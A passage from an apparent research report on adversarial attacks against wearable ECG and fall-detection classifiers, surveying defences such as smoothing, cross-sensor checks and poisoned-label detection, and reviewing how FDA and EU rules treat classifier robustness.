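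They also attacked the smoothed classifiers with a version of PGD that limits the total size of the change. At the largest limit tested, smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 32% on the movement recordings and from 100% to 96% on the chlorine data. Smoothing helped most where the classifier was already fairly robust.

None of these datasets contained ECGs. *CPR* reports that smoothing scored 0.632 on attacked ECGs, the same as the CPR method, and did not lower the score on clean ones. The practical obstacle is computing time, since Dong and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per recording. A fall detector that checks only a few suspicious impacts a day could process that many, but a patch that classifies 8,640 ten-second windows a day would need over 8 million classifications.

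### Checking sensors against one another

An attacker who controls one of several devices cannot change what the others report. Kurniawan and colleagues, who had attacked activity recognition through a single device, used this to look for the compromised one in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023). They trained a network that still works when someone removes any device's readings, and compared its answers with and without each device. The program suspects device r if, for some activity c,

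P(c | all devices) > α and P(c | all devices) − P(c | all except r) > β,

where α and β are thresholds. If the network is confident that the wearer is sitting only as long as it includes the wrist sensor, the wrist sensor is suspect. The system can then continue without it.

The team tested the check on two people from the MHealth recordings, who wore three devices each. It identified 92% of the devices that an attacker had used, and 72% of the devices it flagged had been used by an attacker. When used only to detect attacks, it could keep the share of successful attacks it missed under 3% while wrongly flagging no more than 6% of clean windows.

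The attacker knew the classifier but did not try to avoid the check, so this was not a fully adaptive attack. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that no attacker can avoid the check, because an attack works by making one device change the result. That holds when the other sensors can recognise the true activity, but attacks are harder to detect when they cannot. For attacks through the wrist device that turned standing into sitting, the share of compromised devices found fell to 79%. An adaptive attacker would choose targets like that. Fall detection might have the same weakness, because a slow slide to the floor could produce readings similar to those of sitting down on all three devices.

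### Finding poisoned training data

Checks on training data have to distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave three language models short stretches of phone and watch data with false activity labels. They prompted the models to reason step by step about whether the label fitted the readings and to suggest the right one if it didn't. When given three correctly labelled examples of each activity, all three models detected and corrected every false label.

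These perfect scores come from tests on poisoned samples only, so a program that called everything poisoned would have the same detection rate. Choosing the right replacement is harder, so the models did learn something from the examples, but their false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal, is unknown. In a training set of 30,000 windows with 150 flipped labels, a checker that found all 150 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 1,640 warnings, fewer than one in ten of them correct.

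Some labels were flipped between similar activities, such as sitting and standing, as a careful attacker would do. Nobody tried to design poisoned data that the language models would fail to detect. The data also had to leave the owner's control because the models ran on other companies' servers.

Singha and colleagues made the training of their gesture radar more resistant by giving priority to examples with reliable labels. They report that this was highly effective against all three of their label-flipping attacks. In fall detection, however, the gentlest falls are the ones most easily confused with sitting down, so a program that gives ambiguous examples low priority might set aside the genuine falls that are most important for training.

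### Safeguards outside the classifier

A monitor can also be made safer without improving its classifier. The safeguards below work at different points between the patient's body and the person who answers the call.

| Safeguard | What it can stop or limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated data from the sensor onwards | Changes on the radio link, in the phone or on the way to the cloud | False signals at the sensor, compromised firmware |
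| Shielding and damping | Radio waves or sound aimed at the sensor | Software intrusions, a forging device next to the skin |
| Signal-quality checks | Crude or jagged interference | Smooth perturbations, a replayed healthy signal |
| Alarm when data stop | A removed or dead device, a blocked connection | Any attack that keeps believable data flowing |
| Manual button | Events that the classifier misses | An unconscious or confused wearer, a blocked alert |
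| Check-in calls | Any attack, from the next call onwards | Emergencies that cannot wait for the call |
| Second independent sensor | Attacks on one sensor | Attacks on a phone or server that both share |
| Human review | Small perturbations that a person sees past | Stretches that nobody looks at, convincing forgeries |

A sensor can authenticate its data by attaching a code that only it can produce, so that the receiver rejects any data whose code does not match. This would block the edits to finished recordings that most computer experiments assume. But genuine data can mislead if they arrive in the wrong order. Vashagh and Vashagh (2026), in *ConformalShift*, attacked an ECG monitor that reports a set of plausible labels for each heartbeat. This kind of monitor can catch a premature beat from the heart's lower chambers even when its classifier rates "normal" as more likely.

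The monitor includes the label if its score passes a threshold, which it adjusts as doctors' verdicts arrive. Each confirmed miss makes the monitor noticeably more likely to include the label, and each success makes it slightly less likely. An attacker can reorder earlier heartbeats and their verdicts to delay a miss until after the target beat, without changing any recordings, labels or scores. The attack suppressed 4 of 6 eligible beats with one classifier and 6 of 10 with another, while random reordering suppressed 4.4% and 12.0%, respectively. On a second dataset, the attack suppressed 5 of 15 with each classifier.

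The numbers are small, and the attacker knew the whole system. When Vashagh and Vashagh halved the distance an event could move, the first result fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6. They suggest authenticating timestamps, rejecting stale verdicts and limiting sudden threshold changes, but tested none of these.

The evidence for shielding is indirect. Salt water protected the implants that Foo Kune and colleagues tested, and the case made a large difference to how sound affected the phones that Trippel and colleagues tested. A conductive layer or a better-damped case should therefore help, but an ECG electrode has to touch the skin, so it cannot be sealed off completely.

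Signal-quality checks can do harm. Massiani, Haverbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Robust screening of atrial fibrillation with distribution classification*, ran algorithms from the 2017 competition on one-minute ECGs recorded with a hand-held device in German pharmacies. One algorithm rejected 84.5% of the recordings as noise and detected no atrial fibrillation. Its accuracy was still 94.6%, because few of the people had the condition. This failure occurred without an attack, on recordings from a device unfamiliar to the algorithm. An attacker could cause the same failure deliberately by making the signal just noisy enough for the monitor to discard it.

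Massiani and colleagues' own program detects fibrillation using only the times between heartbeats. It found between 71% and 78% of fibrillation cases in the pharmacy recordings, whether it was trained on those recordings or on a set of hospital ECGs. They did not test it against smooth perturbations, but these barely change the times between beats, so such a program might resist them unless they caused errors in the software that locates the beats.

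An alarm for missing data would catch the simplest sabotage and some accidents, such as the silent cut-off in iRhythm's patch. It would also go off whenever someone charges a watch or walks out of range.

A manual button does not depend on the classifier, but people in the Cambridge study rarely used the alarms they had. Check-in calls require neither the classifier nor a button press. If a fall can happen at any time, a call every T hours finds the person after T/2 hours on average, which is 12 hours for a daily call. To reduce the average to an hour, someone would have to call every two hours, day and night. A daily call therefore protects well against lying undiscovered for days, but poorly against an ordinary long lie.

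The value of a second sensor depends on how the monitor combines the two. Suppose each sensor independently detects 80% of falls and an attack cuts one sensor's rate to 24%. If either sensor can raise an alert, the pair still detects 1 − 0.76 × 0.2 ≈ 85% of falls. If both must agree, the pair detects 0.24 × 0.8 ≈ 19%. Accepting an alert from either sensor therefore protects against attacks that hide emergencies. Google's pulse detector requires its checks to agree, which protects against faked emergencies.

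One proposal for human review is to send doctors the cases about which the classifier is least certain. Wiedeman and Wang's results suggest that an attack can defeat this method. On clean single-lead recordings, about 85% of the undefended group's "certain" answers were right, averaged over all possible cut-offs for certainty. Under the stronger smooth attack, only 8% were right. Adversarial training kept the figure at 69%.

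A random sample is harder to manipulate. If technicians reviewed a random 1% of the ten-second windows that the classifier had passed as normal, they would see at least one window of a missed hour-long arrhythmia with probability 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 97%. They would have to review about 86 windows, or 14 minutes of signal, per patient per day. The method suits long arrhythmias, provided the technicians look soon enough, but they would have only a 1% chance of seeing a fall that fills one window.

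### Treating a suspicious signal as an emergency

A monitor that can recognise a suspicious signal also needs a way to respond to it. The fall detector in the earlier illustration catches 80% of falls normally and 24% under attack, so an attack hides 56 of every 100 falls. The check on Kurniawan and colleagues' three devices missed 3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of clean windows. If the fall detector had an equally good check and treated every flag as a fall, it would recover about 54 of those 56 hidden falls, raising its sensitivity under attack to 78%.

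False alarms from the check would affect every wearer, whether or not anyone was attacking them. If the check ran only after an impact, and a normal day contained 20 impacts, the monitor would declare 1.2 false emergencies a day. It could prompt the wearer first and call only if there was no reply. If wearers failed to answer one prompt in 20, each would still cause about 22 unnecessary calls a year, and a million wearers would cause 60,000 a day. Limiting this to one call per wearer per year would require the check to flag no more than about 0.27% of clean windows. Stricter thresholds could achieve that, but the check would then miss more attacks.

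A long-lasting rhythm gives the monitor more windows to examine. At a 6% false-alarm rate, a patch would flag about 518 clean windows a day. If errors were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut this to about two a day and still catch an attack on any given three windows 91% of the time. But real errors cluster, because a loose electrode spoils many windows in succession.

The rule also gives the attacker a new weakness to exploit. If a suspicious signal triggers a call, anyone who can disturb the sensor can summon an ambulance without knowing anything about the classifier. If the monitor discards suspicious signals without alerting anyone, the same disturbance can hide an emergency. The right response depends on how long the patient can wait. For possible atrial fibrillation, the watch can prompt the wearer to take another recording. After a hard impact, followed by a minute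 without movement and no answer to the prompt, there is good reason to call even if the signal is unreliable.

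## What regulators require makers to show

Whether anyone outside the company examines a monitor's defences depends first on whether the law treats the monitor as a medical device. In the United States, that depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do, judged largely by the maker's own claims. Software that looks for signs of a disease is normally a device, so two features of the same watch can have different legal statuses.

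### A rhythm notice and a fall alarm

Apple's irregular rhythm notification looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, so it is a medical device. The FDA first authorised it in 2018 and put it in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

Apple sells its watch's fall detection as a safety feature, and neither Apple nor Google appears to have FDA clearance for its fall detector. A fall is an event rather than a disease, and a watch that calls for help does not diagnose the cause. Google's loss-of-pulse detector does have clearance, although both it and the fall detector can automatically call emergency services. A company that advertised a fall detector for patients with a particular illness would probably be making a medical claim.

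In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on "general wellness" products, which it largely leaves unregulated. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains that software intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, falls outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for other products with the same purpose. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the FDA now expressly applies this policy to wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure or heart rate variability without piercing the skin. The readings must serve wellness purposes only, pose no safety risk and not replace an authorised device.

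Such a wearable may even suggest seeing a health professional. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the message may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include clinical thresholds, and the product may not give ongoing alerts meant to manage a condition. Apple's notice mentions atrial fibrillation, so it remains a device. But another company could measure heart rate variability from the same times between beats and tell the wearer that a check-up might be helpful. A perturbation that altered those times could suppress either message. Only Apple's would have gone through FDA review, but a wearer might easily mistake one for the other.

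Fall detection does not fit the revised guidance well, because calling an ambulance does not encourage a healthy lifestyle. The revision therefore seems to leave the regulatory status of fall detection roughly unchanged. The FDA may clarify that status in its separate policy on device software, which it was expected to update, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*.

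### What section 524B adds

Since 29 March 2023, makers who ask the FDA to authorise a "cyber device" have had to meet the security requirements in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts any device with a Bluetooth link or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, so a heart patch that communicates only with a phone would qualify. A device already on the market comes under the section when its maker submits a change that needs review.

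The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, in which outsiders can report flaws to the maker and the maker tells users about them. The maker must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, release routine patches on a regular cycle and fix critical flaws as soon as possible. It must supply a list of the device's software components so that the maker can tell whether a newly discovered flaw in one of them affects the device.

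The FDA's guidance describes how to meet these duties. It is not binding, and makers can use other methods that satisfy the law. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the February 2026 version mainly updates references from the old quality rules to the new ones.

The maker first produces a threat model, which maps the whole system, including phones and servers, and identifies where an attacker could interfere and what would stop them. For hospital networks, the FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay data. In most computer experiments on ECGs, the attacker has no more access than this. The maker should also explain how the system would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, which is especially relevant when a classifier runs on a shared server.

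The FDA wants makers to judge a security risk by how easily somebody could exploit the vulnerability, because past incidents cannot show how likely an attack is. A company therefore can't dismiss adversarial examples just because nobody has documented one harming a patient, but it could still argue that such attacks are hard to carry out.

The FDA recommends that makers test each security control, search for known vulnerabilities, and run penetration tests, in which people try to break into the product. The maker should report who did the penetration testing, how independent they were, how long it took and what they found. The FDA also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails.

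An adversarial example could pass all these tests because it has the right format and its values lie within the normal range. Software that handles malformed data perfectly may still misclassify it. Authentication has a similar limit, as the FDA acknowledges, because it can show that nobody altered the data in transit but not that the data are valid.

One passage in the FDA's guidance could cover adversarial examples. The agency points out that a software fault may be acceptable when it occurs only occasionally, but that an attacker might find a way to trigger it continuously. Much the same is true of a classifier's mistakes, so a conscientious maker could conclude that it should test how easily someone can provoke them.

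But the guidance doesn't mention adversarial examples, and its only reference to AI is a note that the general security objectives apply to devices that contain it. Its advice on modifications could even draw attention away from the classifier. The FDA recommends much less paperwork for changes unlikely to affect security, and its examples include an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining a rhythm classifier seems to fit that description, yet it can change which perturbations fool the classifier.

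### The unfinished guidance on AI

The security section of the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, discusses data poisoning and model evasion (altering an input so that a model errs).

The draft's advice on data would also help. The FDA recommends that makers describe who labelled the recordings, what instructions they had and how the maker would correct wrong labels. It wants several people to label each recording without knowing one another's answers. It also recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally collecting them at different sites from the training data. The main purpose is to prevent bias and honest mistakes, but a dishonest labeller would also find it harder to pass off falls as sitting down if colleagues labelled the same recordings.

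None of this is in force. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA made finishing it only a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the following twelve months. The FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

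The FDA's final guidance may be shorter than the draft. Two large trade associations complained that the draft partly repeated existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). In early 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, spoke of eliminating at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health. He also promised a new framework for AI that would reduce regulation and rely more on monitoring products after sale, Mondaq reports. Such monitoring would be poor at detecting adversarial attacks, because they look like ordinary misses.

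### European law names adversarial examples

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also covers software based on the maker's intended purpose and excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that monitors a bodily process is normally in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors a vital sign whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. For both classes, an independent body must assess the maker's evidence before sale. The maker must manage security risks according to the state of the art and protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it working properly. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples.

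Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs an independent assessment, so a class IIa or IIb heart rhythm monitor that uses machine learning would qualify.

The words "where appropriate" could allow a maker to argue that authentication and a sealed case are enough. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy under attack. It also refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties, which describes an intruder better than a patient who deceives their own monitor.

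As of December 2026, makers of rhythm monitors do not have to comply with Article 15. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028. In December 2025 it also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Any equivalent duty would then have to come from the rules on medical devices.

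A fall detector sold as a consumer safety feature would probably fall outside both laws but within the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products in general. The act puts health-monitoring wearables that are not medical devices in a category with stricter checks. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties, including secure design and security updates, start on 11 December 2027. Like section 524B, the act concerns software security in general and does not specifically require makers to test a classifier against perturbed signals.

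### What the public can see

When the FDA clears a device by comparing it with one already on the market, it publishes a summary of the evidence. The figures in Apple's summary for its rhythm notification measure ordinary accuracy, and nobody can infer from them how the classifier would perform under attack.

It is unknown how many summaries for arrhythmia detectors report an adversarial test, and none were searched for this report. A count would require checking the summaries of all machine-learning arrhythmia detectors cleared since section 524B took effect for any test on deliberately altered signals.

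Makers may run such tests even if the count is zero, because threat models and penetration-test reports go to the FDA in the full submission, most of which stays confidential. The FDA suggests that makers give users a component list, instructions for secure set-up and the date when support will end, but it doesn't suggest sharing test results. A hospital choosing between two heart patches could therefore learn which software libraries each contains, but not how easily someone could fool either classifier.

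Europe's medical device rules require a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most wearable monitors don't need one. The AI Act would improve matters slightly by requiring makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions the levels of accuracy, robustness and security they have tested. If the main part of the Act stops covering medical devices, that duty may no longer apply to their makers.

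### Should makers have to run attack tests?

Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this weakness, and outsiders can't easily test for it without the model. The maker has both the model and the recordings it collected to measure accuracy, so it could run a white-box attack on a computer without recruiting new patients.

The existing recordings would often be enough for a rough answer. Apple's classifier notified 124 people with atrial fibrillation in the study behind its summary. If an attack on those recordings hid the condition in half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about

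1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 124) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a classifier that an attack nearly always defeats from one that usually withstands it.

The case against requiring adversarial tests is that patients have come to harm through other kinds of failure. No adversarial test would have found the transmission limit in iRhythm's patch or the disabled step in Philips' service, and both failures involved reported deaths. Contec's bedside monitor had flaws that let an intruder falsify the readings directly. A company with a limited testing budget could reasonably spend it on authentication, alarms for missing data and trials with more varied patients before testing for adversarial perturbations.

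A pass mark would also be hard to set. Almost any classifier would pass or fail depending on the perturbation budget, which is how much the attacker may alter the signal, and nobody has agreed on a realistic budget for an ECG or an accelerometer. Makers might train their classifiers to resist the official attack but leave them vulnerable to others, or give up accuracy that patients need every day.

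These are good reasons not to set a pass mark yet, but weaker reasons not to publish results. A regulator could ask makers to report what the attacker knew, the maximum size of the perturbation in physical units such as millivolts or g, and the share of patients whose event the attack hid completely. The regulator would not need to publish the perturbations themselves. Makers would then have some reason to compete on robustness, and regulators would learn what a realistic threshold might be.

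Such a rule in FDA device reviews would cover heart rhythm alerts but miss most consumer fall detectors. Yet a hidden fall is much more likely than a hidden arrhythmia to leave an older person waiting for help. To cover fall detectors, lawmakers would have to regulate the automatic emergency call function, whether or not the maker claims the device detects a disease.
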